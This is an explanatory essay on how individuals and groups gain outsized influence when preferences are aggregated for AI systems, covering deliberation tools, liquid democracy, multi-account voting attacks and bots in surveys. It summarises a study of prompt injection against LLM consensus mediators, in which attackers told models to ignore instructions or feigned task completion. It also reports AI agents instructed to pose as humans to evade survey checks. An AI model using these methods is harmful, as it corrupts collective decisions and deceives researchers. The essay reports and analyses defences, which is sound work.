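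The rule of one vote per statement doesn't limit how many statements a person writes or votes on. Someone who votes on 300 statements affects more results than someone who votes on ten, much as a prolific rater does in preference data.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis in a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of a few dozen votes per person. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded those with broad support into principles for training. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

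That comparison is encouraging about the result, but it doesn't test whether participants had equal influence. Each participant had one vote on a statement, while the people who merged and reworded the statements could change any of them. A second vote on the finished principles would have let participants check the editing.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, automates the writing stage. It tries to produce a single statement that a small group can accept:

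1. About five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the software combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner.
4. The participants criticise the winner, and the first model writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account.
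5. The participants rank the revised statements themselves, and the top one becomes the group's statement.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the third step as a simulated election in which everyone has one ballot, so a long opinion carries no more weight than a short one at that point. But the ballots are predictions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers each person's support for a statement instead of asking for it. If the predictions are less accurate for unusual opinions than for common ones, people with unusual opinions still get one ballot each, but those ballots are less likely to match their views.

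Tessler and colleagues published the main study of the system in 2024. It involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time. The revised statements also incorporated criticisms from the minority. The convergence is harder to interpret, because a persuasive statement that ignored one participant could also bring a group's views together.

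Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. The developers chose that aim before participants wrote anything, and could instead have had the system describe where people disagreed.

### Steering the statement with one opinion

Because participants write in ordinary language, one of them can address the model instead of the group, which security researchers call prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested it on opinions from the Habermas Machine study, using 62 policy questions with three to six opinions each. For each question, the researchers replaced one opinion with an attack and had seven small language models write a consensus statement with and without the attack. A classifier then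 labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or being ambiguous.

Attackers told the model to ignore its instructions, or pretended that it had finished its task and then gave it a new one. Their texts ranged from direct orders and emotional appeals to false statistics and invented endorsements by Nobel Prize winners. All the default models were vulnerable to some extent. Attacks worked best when they read like rational instructions and when the group was closely divided.

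Part of the effect measured in divided groups is the ordinary influence of one person in five. If five people split three to two and an attacker replaces one of the three, two of the original participants remain on each side. A participant who honestly changed sides would also have reversed that majority. Comparing each attack with a plain statement of the same view would separate this ordinary influence from steering. Reversing a unanimous group would be much stronger evidence of steering.

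The experiment also left out the later steps of the Habermas Machine, in which a hijacked statement would have to win the simulated election and then survive the participants' own ranking. The models whose size is public had roughly 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would behave.

The researchers' defence has three parts. A separate model finds and deletes attack texts, another step reduces each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and reinforcement learning trains the writing model to follow the majority's position. The detector caught 99.3 percent of the attack texts and deleted no honest opinions, although attackers who knew how it worked could write less obvious attacks. The combined defence greatly reduced the number of statements that opposed the majority's position.

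Reducing an opinion to a position and some reasons caps individual influence, because a forceful essay then counts for little more than two plain sentences. It can also discard important conditions, such as when someone supports a policy only if it comes with compensation. The Habermas Machine was meant to find wording that the minority could accept too, but training it for majority rule may produce statements that reliably follow the majority without being acceptable to the minority.

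### Views that summaries leave out

A participant can also lose influence without anyone attacking the system. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models' summaries of public opinions. In one part of the study, 1,000 Americans wrote about tariffs and another 1,000 wrote about how AI had changed their lives. They also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

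Every model represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the difference. The self-described minorities and the people with unusual opinions hardly overlapped. Many people who felt alone had fairly common views that they expressed with uncertainty. In contrast, one person who used AI to brew kombucha didn't realize this was unusual.

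These gaps are small, and the scoring model's judgments had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their exact size. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, so nobody gained by submitting first. Scores stopped improving at around 100 opinions, so organisers who collect more may widen participation without getting a better summary.

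A 500-word summary of 1,000 opinions has half a word for each, so equal voice can't mean equal space. One fairer method is to produce several statements and count each person's support towards only one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes a rule of this kind. If 100 people are to get five statements, each statement is assigned to the 20 people who support it most, and the next has to appeal to those who remain. A united bloc of 60 gets three statements and a bloc of 40 gets two. As in the Habermas Machine, though, a model predicts which statements each person supports.

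### The mediator as the largest influence

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI can summarise thousands of contributions and so replace teams of trained facilitators. This saves work but concentrates influence. Ten facilitators have different blind spots and can catch each other's mistakes, whereas one model writing every summary is effectively a single summariser. In the Habermas Machine, participants can reject a candidate statement, but the software shows them only statements that its models wrote and selected.

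An organiser could measure this influence by running the leave-one-out test on the participants, then repeating the process with all of them and a different model. If changing the model alters the final text more than removing any one person does, the mediator has the most influence. None of these studies makes that comparison. The 18 summarisers tested had average scores between 0.55 and 0.62, which hints that changing the model might have little effect, though models with similar scores can still write different texts. All 18 shared the same bias against self-described minorities, so rotating among such models would not remove it.

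*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which participants' AI agents share the writing of group statements. Each participant has an agent that represents their opinion, and any agent can propose a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The agents rank the proposals, and the software combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which is based on head-to-head majorities. Participants can edit or withdraw what their agents write. But if all the agents run on the same language model, they may leave out the same things.

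### How delegation helps and harms

Influence also becomes unequal when people delegate their votes. In liquid democracy, a person can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. If Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. Supporters hope that people who haven't studied an issue will delegate to people who have.

Delegated voting is risky because all the votes a delegate holds are right or wrong together. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, give an example in which one voter is right 80 percent of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. If everyone delegates to the best voter, the group is right 80 percent of the time, whereas a large group that votes directly is almost always right if its members' errors are independent. The two methods are equally accurate with three voters,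 but with 11, direct voting is right about 90 percent of the time.

The table extends the example to 101 voters and adds a case in which the others are barely better than a coin flip.

| Votes the delegate casts | Effective number of voters | Group accuracy if the others are right 67% of the time | Group accuracy if the others are right 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no delegation) | 101 | over 99.9% | 68% |
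| 11 | 48 | 99.6% | 79% |
| 21 | 20 | 95% | 80% |
| 31 | 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 51 or more | under 4 | 80% | 80% |

In the first case any delegation does harm, and in the second it helps a lot. An organiser who can't tell which case applies could cap the delegate at 11 votes, which is nearly as good as the best choice in each case. With 51 votes, the delegate has just over half the weight and decides every outcome.

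If voters' errors are independent, the best weight for each voter is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is their chance of being right. The delegate in the example should therefore get twice the weight of someone who is right two thirds of the time, but about 17 times the weight of someone who is right 52 percent of the time. Delegating whole votes is a crude way to reach those weights. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021) studies a version in which people can delegate part of a vote. In the example, each of the other 100 voters should delegate about 1 percent of their vote if they are right two thirds of the time, and about 14 percent if they are right 52 percent of the time.

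### The impossibility result and the ceiling

Voters can't reliably avoid the problem by delegating more carefully. Kahng and colleagues prove that if each voter decides by looking only at the people they know, no delegation rule can both make some large groups noticeably more accurate and never make a large group noticeably less accurate. The result holds even when people delegate only to someone more competent than themselves.

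The proof relies on the fact that voters can't see whether many others are delegating to the same people. If a delegation rule ever helps, it must lead people to delegate in some situation, for example when they know ten people and trust three of them. Kahng and colleagues construct a society in which a huge number of voters are in that situation and all trust the same three. If each of the three is right 70 percent of the time, all three are wrong 2.7 percent of the time, and the votes they hold then produce the wrong result. Direct voting in the same society is almost always right, so delegation lowers accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points however many people join.

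A central organiser who can see the whole network can avoid this. Under a method called GreedyCap, the organiser finds the person whom the most voters trust, assigns that person votes up to a ceiling, sets everyone involved aside and repeats the process with the rest. Kahng and colleagues prove that this meets both requirements if the ceiling grows with the number of voters n, but more slowly than √(log n). Using natural logarithms, √(log n) rises only from 3.7 for a million voters to 4.8 for eight billion. These figures aren't recommended ceilings, because the theorem only concerns how fast the ceiling grows. The theorem also has to hold for every possible network, whereas the ceiling of 11 only had to work in one simple example.

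In unusual cases, delegation can make a group less accurate even if nobody may hold more than two votes. Suppose 50 people are certain to vote correctly and 49 are certain to vote wrongly. Of the remaining two voters, one is right two thirds of the time and the other is right one third of the time. If both vote, the group needs only one of them to be right, so it decides correctly 78 percent of the time. If the weaker voter delegates to the stronger, the group is right only 67 percent of the time. Kahng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that nobody is close to always right or always wrong.

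### Whether delegation limits itself

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2021) later argued that the worst case is unrealistic. In its model, people can delegate to anyone in the population, and they choose at random, with probabilities that depend on competence. In one version, less competent people are more likely to delegate but choose their delegates without regard to competence. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and more competent people are somewhat more likely to be chosen. In both, the most votes anyone holds very probably grows no faster than the logarithm of the population, which only doubles between a thousand people and a million. The average competence of those who vote also rises, so delegation meets the two requirements without a cap on the votes one person can hold.

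The argument depends on people choosing independently. It would no longer hold if half the population knew the same celebrity, or if there were a public list of the most popular delegates. Halpern and colleagues therefore show that concentration isn't inevitable, but they don't show that organisers can ignore it.

A hard ceiling also has a practical weakness, because people can always copy a popular delegate's ballot. The delegate would keep the same influence, but the records would no longer show it. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) cite this objection in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*. They propose asking people to name two delegates they trust and letting software choose between them to limit the most votes any one delegate holds. In a model where people have no bias towards popular delegates, this maximum grows as a power of the population when each person names one delegate,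 but no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the population when each names two. Simulations with some bias also showed a large improvement with two names, and a third added little. This method loses less information than a ceiling does, because every vote still goes to someone the voter trusts.

Neither method helps if many delegates make the same mistake. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study votes in which people choose delegates before a potentially misleading public report appears. Suppose 1,000 ordinary voters are right 60 percent of the time whatever the report says. They delegate to 100 enthusiasts, who are right 95 percent of the time if the report is accurate and 35 percent if it isn't. If accurate and misleading reports are equally likely, the enthusiasts are right 65 percent of the time on average, so delegating to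 them looks sensible. But their majority is almost always right after an accurate report and almost always wrong after a misleading one, so delegation lowers the group's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to about 50, even though no delegate holds more than about 1 percent of the votes.

Under Gilbert and colleagues' safest rule, voters delegate only to people who would be more accurate no matter which report appeared. This rule may allow very little delegation, and voters need an outside source to tell them who those people are.

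### The Pirate Party and blockchain organisations

Germany's Pirate Party used liquid democracy on a large scale from 2010, through the LiquidFeedback platform. One member, a linguistics professor, collected so many delegations that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his "vote was like a decree." *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's records up to late 2013, which cover 13,836 users and about 499,000 votes on 6,517 proposals. Only 38 people ever held more than 100 delegations.

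Without the delegated votes, 84.9 percent of the results would have been the same. When powerful delegates had enough votes to decide a result, they reversed it only about a third of the time, because they usually voted with the majority. Kling and colleagues suspect that social pressure from public voting and the threat of losing delegations restrained them.

The other 15 percent of results is still a sizable share. Proposals typically needed two thirds of the vote. As people who voted directly gained experience, their approval rate fell from about 80 percent to below 50, but delegated votes kept the overall rate near 70. So the delegates may have mainly kept proposals passing. Nobody can say whether those decisions were better, and the researchers warn that delegates who showed restraint in the past may not do so in the future. Many members stopped using the platform during a dispute over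 these delegates' power, which is a drawback even if the delegates behaved well.

Another objection, from Caragiannis and Micha (2019), is that misinformed people may delegate to someone who shares their mistake. Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that people choose delegates mainly by trust and reputation, usually before a particular issue arises. In the records discussed above, Kling and colleagues found that delegators had agreed with their future delegates on 61 percent of earlier votes, compared with 51 percent for random pairs. This fits the reply fairly well but doesn't show that the trusted delegates were better informed.

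Blockchain organisations usually give each token one vote, so people with more tokens have more votes. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a study which found that fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled more than half the votes in 17 of 21 such organisations. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) cites other research which found that delegates in 18 organisations voted on only about a third of proposals. In these organisations, powerful delegates may be a bigger problem when they don't vote than when they vote badly.

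### When popular delegates don't vote

Li and Pournaras simulated this problem using ballots from a vote on local spending in the Swiss town of Aarau. They took 222 voters who had also answered a survey and assumed that the less expert half would delegate their votes to the most expert tenth. They then removed the 30 percent of delegates who held the most delegations, as an attacker might, and counted how many people's votes were lost.

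| What each delegating voter provides | Votes lost if delegations are hidden | Votes lost if delegations are public and people follow the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 30% | 51% |
| Up to three delegates, in order | 21% | 42% |
| Ranked delegates and a ballot of their own | 3% | 3% |

Public delegation does harm by making popular delegates more popular. The most popular one received 14 percent of first-choice delegations when people couldn't see each other's choices, and 64 percent under strong herding. When delegates could also delegate, the effective number of delegates fell from about 10 to about 1. Li and Pournaras therefore propose encrypting delegations until voting ends. But no one has measured how strongly people follow the crowd when they delegate, and the right-hand column uses the highest level the researchers consider plausible.

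The 3 percent in the bottom row consists only of the failed delegates' own missing votes, because everyone whose delegates fail falls back on their own ballot. This assumes that every delegating voter fills in a complete backup ballot, and someone with the time to do that has less reason to delegate. The backup also does not limit the influence of a popular delegate who does vote.

### When expertise is uneven

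In the example of 101 voters, equal votes match the expert's 80 percent accuracy once the others are right about 54 percent of the time. Below that level, equal votes are less accurate than the expert, by 12 percentage points when the others are right 52 percent of the time. Larger groups can match the expert with less individual skill, but if the others are only guessing, adding more independent voters doesn't help.

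Strnad suggests that less informed people could cast only part of their vote instead of delegating it. In the 52 percent case, each of them would cast about 6 percent of a vote and the expert would cast a whole one, which produces the best weights without making anyone a delegate. Strnad assumes that people know how likely they are to be right and all want the correct answer. Overconfident voters would cast too much of their vote, and anyone with a stake in the outcome would cast all of it.

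If the vote is about what people want, giving experts more weight can make the result worse. In a simulation, Li and Pournaras compared results with the outcome if everyone voted. When the less expert half did not vote, the result agreed with that outcome on 84.7 percent of comparisons between projects. When they all delegated to experts who voted on their own preferences, agreement fell to 82.5 percent. The delegators were younger than the experts, and the experts gave few points to a free clothes exchange and a boule project that the delegators supported.

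Agreement rose to 90.8 percent when each delegate instead cast the average ballot of everyone they represented, including themselves. To do that, a delegate must know what those people want, but encrypted delegations would hide even their identities until voting ended.

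## Multiple accounts and coordinated groups

Equal votes, weight ceilings and per-rater limits all apply to accounts, so a person can get around them by opening more accounts. Under some rules, the same money buys more influence when it is split across several accounts. Identity checks can help against one person with many accounts, but not against real people who agree on their answers beforehand.

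### Splitting under a square-root rule

Suppose an organisation gives each account the square root of its tokens in votes. Someone who spreads w tokens evenly over n accounts gets

n × √(w/n) = √n × √w votes,

which is √n times as many as they would get from one account. In the earlier example of one holder with 10,000 tokens and 99 others with 100 each, the square root cut the large holder's share of the votes to 9 percent. If that holder opens 100 accounts with 100 tokens in each, the share goes back to just over 50 percent, as if each token carried one vote. With 10,000 accounts it reaches 91 percent.

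Supporters of square-root voting have argued that fees make this impractical. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, worked out how much fees help. If each account costs c tokens to open and vote with, the holder does best to leave c tokens in each one, which gives

votes = tokens / (2√c).

| What the large holder does | Accounts | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
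| Keeps one account | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| Splits when each account costs 100 tokens | 50 | 500 | 34% |
| Splits when each account costs 1 token | 5,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

Fees lower the number of votes, but someone with twice the tokens still gets twice the votes, as under one token, one vote. Splitting gains the holder votes until the fee per account reaches about a quarter of their tokens, which in the example is 2,500 tokens, or 25 times what each small holder has. The organiser could waive the fee for each person's first account, but would then need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

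The result covers every concave rule, where each extra token adds less than the one before. Rules that reduce the influence of large holdings more also reward splitting them across accounts more. Under a fourth-root rule, 10,000 tokens in one account give 10 votes, but if each account costs one token, splitting the tokens across many accounts gives about 5,700. A weaker version of the theorem covers any rule based only on an account's balance, including a fixed ceiling on votes per account.

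Bennett and colleagues then took the ten most recent proposals as of April 2026 at each of five blockchain organisations and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to match all the votes cast. Organisations like these normally count one vote per token, so the two right-hand columns are hypothetical.

| Organisation | One token, one vote | Square root, with splitting | Fourth root, with splitting |
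|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

On Uniswap, the same $74,900 kept in a single account would have produced only 0.38 percent of the votes needed. These figures assume that everyone except the attacker keeps their tokens where they are. If the other large holders also split their tokens, the cost of an attack would return to roughly the left-hand column, and the square root would only have increased the number of accounts. Bennett and colleagues also note that a visible attack might bring out more defenders, but the turnout would have to be very large to offset discounts of a thousandfold or more.

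### Voting rules that make extra accounts useless

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes. Majority rule fails this test, because a second vote can break a tie. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified all the false-name-proof rules that treat every option alike and never leave anyone worse off for voting. With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks an option if every vote favours it and otherwise flips a coin. A vote of 100 to 1 therefore leads to a coin flip, as does 51 to 50. With more options, such a rule either picks one at random or draws two at random and decides between them in the same way.

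Guarding against multiple accounts is hardly easier when voters choose a set of items. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) cites a result that, for a restricted class of preferences, each item must pass either with a single vote or only with a unanimous one. If the public chose principles for a chatbot this way, one person could add any principle that needs a single vote or block any that needs unanimity.

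These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, asked what happens if each one costs a fraction c of what winning is worth to the voter. An extra vote may then raise an option's chance of winning by up to c without tempting anyone to cheat. When both options have some votes, the best rule gives the leader a probability of

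½ + c × lead, up to a maximum of 1.

If winning is worth $100 to a voter and an extra account costs $1, c is 0.01. A lead of 30 votes gives an 80 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 50 makes it certain. In a large electorate few results are that close, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice. But the lead needed for certainty grows with the stakes, and would be 50,000 votes if winning were worth $100,000 to a voter.

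The rule also fails if voters can share the cost of extra accounts. When 100 people on the same side split a $1 fee, each pays a cent for a change that all of them want. To resist such groups, the rule has to respond far less to each vote. If 200 people vote for one option and 100 for the other, with c at 0.01, the larger side's chance of winning falls from 100 percent to 50.7 percent. Multiplying the number of voters on both sides by a thousand hardly changes that figure.

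An organiser can instead accept that some people will vote more than once and check whether the lead is too large for the extra votes to explain. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) model each voter as having a random number of identities. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided, and 99 percent vote once while 1 percent vote 20 times. Chance alone typically gives one side a lead of about 60 votes, so a lead of that size would be weak evidence of a real majority. This calculation assumes that the people who vote repeatedly are spread randomly over both sides, which is reasonable for careless duplicates but badly wrong for a coordinated campaign.

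### Two real voters who trade support

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines a programme that rules out account splitting. In this programme, the blockchain organisation Optimism rewards projects for work that has already proved useful, and a selected group of members votes on the amounts. The first round used quadratic voting.

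Suppose Ann cares only about one project and Ben only about another, and each has 100 credits. Voting alone, each gives their own project 10 votes. If each instead puts 50 credits on both projects, each project gets

√50 + √50 = 14.1 votes.

Each voter's cause now gets √2 times as many votes, though neither voter has spent more credits. An even split is best because √x + √(100 − x) is largest when x is 50. In a larger group, if 100 people with 100 different causes each put one credit on every cause, each cause gets 100 votes instead of 10. One person would gain the same amount by splitting their credits among 100 accounts.

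These trades depend on trust, because Ann can do better by breaking the deal. If she puts all 100 credits on her own project while Ben keeps his promise, her project gets 17.1 votes and his gets 7.1. A secret ballot helps prevent them because neither can check how the other voted. It helps less among friends, or in a group that will vote together again next year.

Optimism later moved to averages and medians, and Yu and colleagues found that groups could exploit those too if the organiser ignores voters who give a project nothing. If 20 supporters have voted for a project, five opponents can cut the average by a fifth by each giving it a negligible amount. If nine supporters propose 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, four opponents who each propose almost nothing lower the median from 50 to 30. Counting every absent vote as zero fixes the average, but with a median, any project that fewer than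 half the voters had looked at would get nothing.

### Discounting donors with shared ties

Quadratic funding rewards agreement even when nobody makes a deal. The sponsor's contribution to a project is twice the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over every pair of donors, where cᵢ is the amount donor i gives. If four people give $1 each, the sponsor adds $12. If a fifth person also gives $1, the sponsor adds $20 in total. The formula was meant for selfish donors who each reveal what a project is worth to them. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* proves that it overfunds projects when donors also give for one another's sake.

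The alternative formula in that paper replaces pairs of people with pairs of groups:

contribution = sum over all pairs of groups of √(G × H),

where G is the money from people in the first group who don't belong to the second, and H is the money from people in the second who don't belong to the first. Someone in several groups has their money divided among them. The table applies this to four donors of $1.

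| Ties among the donors | Ordinary formula | Discounted formula |
|---|---|---|
| No two share a group | $12 | $12 |
| Two groups of two | $12 | $4 |
| Three in one group, one outsider | $12 | $3.46 |
| All in one group | $12 | $0 |

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and similar projects, began using such formulas in late 2023 and had to work out which donors belonged to the same group. Public records of event attendance and club membership covered only about 20 percent of donors. Grouping donors who had backed exactly the same projects was easy to evade, because each member of a coordinated group could add a tiny donation to a different project to appear unconnected.

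The platform chose to treat each project's donors as a group and weight each person's membership by how they divided their money. Decoy donations then achieve little. Suppose two fake accounts have $100 each, and nobody else has given to the project they want to promote. Under the ordinary formula, they would attract $200 from the sponsor. If each sends $99 to the project and $1 to a different decoy, they attract about $2. If each gives half its money to its decoy, they attract $50 but give the decoys $100. Grouping donors this way also means that someone who donates to only one project adds nothing to the sponsor's contribution.

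An earlier version of the formula took an additional square root whenever donors had any indirect tie. This guaranteed that a group could not multiply its influence by giving more together. But nearly everyone at Gitcoin was tied to everyone else, so every project received a similar amount. Staff and organisers complained that good projects no longer stood out, and the second version dropped the guarantee.

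Gitcoin's organisers could choose between the old formula, the new one and a blend. Of the 38 funding rounds after the change, 32 used the new formula or a blend, distributing about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The researchers interviewed eight volunteer organisers, who all thought the new formula distributed money better. Six complained that the old one turned funding into a popularity contest. Four worried that the new one gave people less reason to take part, since a small donation no longer reliably attracted a large subsidy.

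Adoption and approval don't show how the allocations changed, and the study didn't report what each project would have received under the old formula or check whether the projects that gained were more useful. One of the researchers had also worked part-time for Gitcoin. In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, the new formula came closer to the ideal level of funding, even when the groups matched people's real loyalties poorly. But the simulations covered one project with unlimited subsidies, whereas Gitcoin's projects compete for a fixed pool.

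One organiser objected that the formula now penalised people for agreeing, even if they had followed the same projects for several rounds and independently concluded that the projects were good. The formula can't distinguish these people from a ring of fake accounts. It would also penalise speakers of a small language who all want a chatbot to handle it properly. Whether the discount is fair depends on what the votes are for. If they are evidence about a project's quality, ten people who rely on the same source provide less evidence than ten who don't. If they express what people need, ten speakers of one language have ten times the need of one, whether or not they know each other.

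### Tying accounts to people

The most obvious remedy is to ask people who they are. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested this for the Pew Research Center on 11,114 people who had joined a US online survey in November 2024. The survey asked for their names and addresses so that Pew could look them up in a commercial file of registered voters. Only 49 percent agreed to give them, and Pew found a match for 36 percent of the whole sample.

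Keeping only the respondents who matched in the identity check made the data worse. Before the check, 7 percent of respondents had answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, a sign that they weren't reading them. Among those who matched, the figure was 12 percent. People who refused to identify themselves were more careful, with a rate of only 3 percent, while some bogus respondents gave details good enough to match, possibly someone else's. Screening with four trap questions, including whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, cut the rate to 1 percent and removed only 18 percent of the sample.

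Trap questions catch careless people, though, and a careful person with ten accounts would pass them all. A check against passports would also be stricter than Pew's, which excluded people who weren't registered to vote. Still, the test shows how many honest participants an identity check can exclude. Such checks also give power to whoever designs them. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists choosing who counts as a member of society as one way to bias an AI system that follows society's values, and compares it to voter suppression. The new US reporting rule already requires prediction market exchanges to collect traders' identities.

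Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person one credential without necessarily revealing their name. Worldcoin uses biometrics, BrightID uses a person's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport collects "stamps" from other services. Bennett and colleagues identify three problems: the schemes may require sensitive data, they exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and people can sell their credentials. If credentials sell for $20 each, 5,000 of them cost $100,000, which is a lot to spend on rigging a survey but little for control of a $300 million treasury.

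Deposits avoid collecting personal data. If each account has to put down $100 for a month, 5,000 accounts tie up $500,000. But the attacker gets the money back, and at 5 percent interest loses only about $2,100. The organiser could confiscate the deposits of fake accounts, but would first have to prove they were fake. A $100 deposit also keeps out honest people who can't spare it.

Bennett and colleagues suggest combining methods instead. A proposal might have to pass both a square-root vote and an ordinary token vote, so that someone who got around the first by splitting tokens across accounts would still need enough tokens to win the second. But this would let a holder with most of the tokens block any proposal. Another option is to require approval from a minimum number of verified people, while letting everyone else vote without identifying themselves.

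When people are invited by lottery, nobody can choose to join, so an organiser who draws names from a list of postal addresses gives no advantage to someone with a thousand email accounts. Mercer reports that polls recruited offline through random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. In an earlier Pew comparison, 1 to 2 percent of people in such panels said yes to ten or more of 16 questions, compared with 8 percent in online samples that anyone could join.

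A lottery also limits coordinated groups, which identity checks don't. A campaign with the support of 1 percent of the population will get about 1 percent of the places, however enthusiastic its members are. But the organiser turns away everyone who wasn't drawn, including people who know the subject well, so a lottery is much better suited to a consultation on what a chatbot should refuse to do than to a forecasting tournament. The people drawn can still have a machine do the work.

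### AI systems as participants

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and evaded standard checks. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents that anyone could set up. Each agent completed the same survey 40 times. The researchers gave it a different invented age and sex each time and told it to claim to be human.

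No single check caught all nine agents. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two commercial agents every time but never flagged several others. An instruction hidden in the page's code caught the five agents that used a free browser extension but none of the other four. Cloudflare's traffic filter caught no agents. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people, though the researchers hadn't trained any agent to write more like a person.

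The agents were also cheap to run. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, while the others cost from 4 cents to $1.81 per survey. The human participants had received £0.75, so all but the most expensive agent could have been profitable, not counting hardware and the work of maintaining accounts.

Maintaining accounts may be the hardest part. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping many believable accounts on a managed panel, where the company tracks devices, past answers and unusual patterns. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, but the distinction is sound. A person who asks a chatbot for help also differs from an agent working alone, and estimates of AI use vary widely depending on which they include.

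- Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions. Only 1 percent of the submissions involved AI help, although 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found AI help in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific and over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They saw no agents working alone.
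- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6 to 41 percent of participants failed its AI tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person.
- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for agents across 12 platforms. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), it judged that chatbots had probably completed fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses, with Mechanical Turk an outlier at 16 percent. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of its authors work for Prolific.

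Some people who failed the AI tests may simply have been careless, since people tested in person probably pay more attention. The direct observations in Guntuku's study are more convincing, although workers who cheat heavily may not have volunteered their chat histories. In that study, 5 percent of the workers produced 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions. A limit on submissions per worker would restrain these workers only if they also submit more in total than others.

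None of these studies counts how many accounts one operator controls, which is what matters for a cap. They also mostly concern people who want to be paid, while someone who wants to change a chatbot's rules doesn't need to profit from each response. At 4 cents each, 1,000 responses cost $40 once the accounts exist. AI also makes those accounts harder to link, because it can give each one its own opinions, writing style and voting history on other subjects.

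### Testing a cap against a budget of accounts

An organiser can test a cap by simulating an attacker with a set number of accounts and reporting how far the result moves. In the earlier preference data example, 20 busy raters gave 4,000 labels each and 500 others gave 40 each. Suppose these honest raters choose the cautious reply half the time, and an attacker willing to supply up to 20,000 labels always chooses the blunt one. The table shows how many percentage points the attacker can lower the estimate by.

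| Attacker's accounts | No ceiling | 200 labels per account | 40 labels per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 22.7 | 8.1 |
| 500 | 8.3 | 22.7 | 24.5 |

Either ceiling works very well against one hostile account. Against 100, the ceiling of 200 makes the damage almost three times as large as it would be with no ceiling, because it discards 76,000 labels from honest busy raters and none from the attacker. The ceiling of 200 stops helping at 24 accounts, and the ceiling of 40 stops helping at 104. A test with a single hostile account is the easiest to run, but it would not have revealed this problem.

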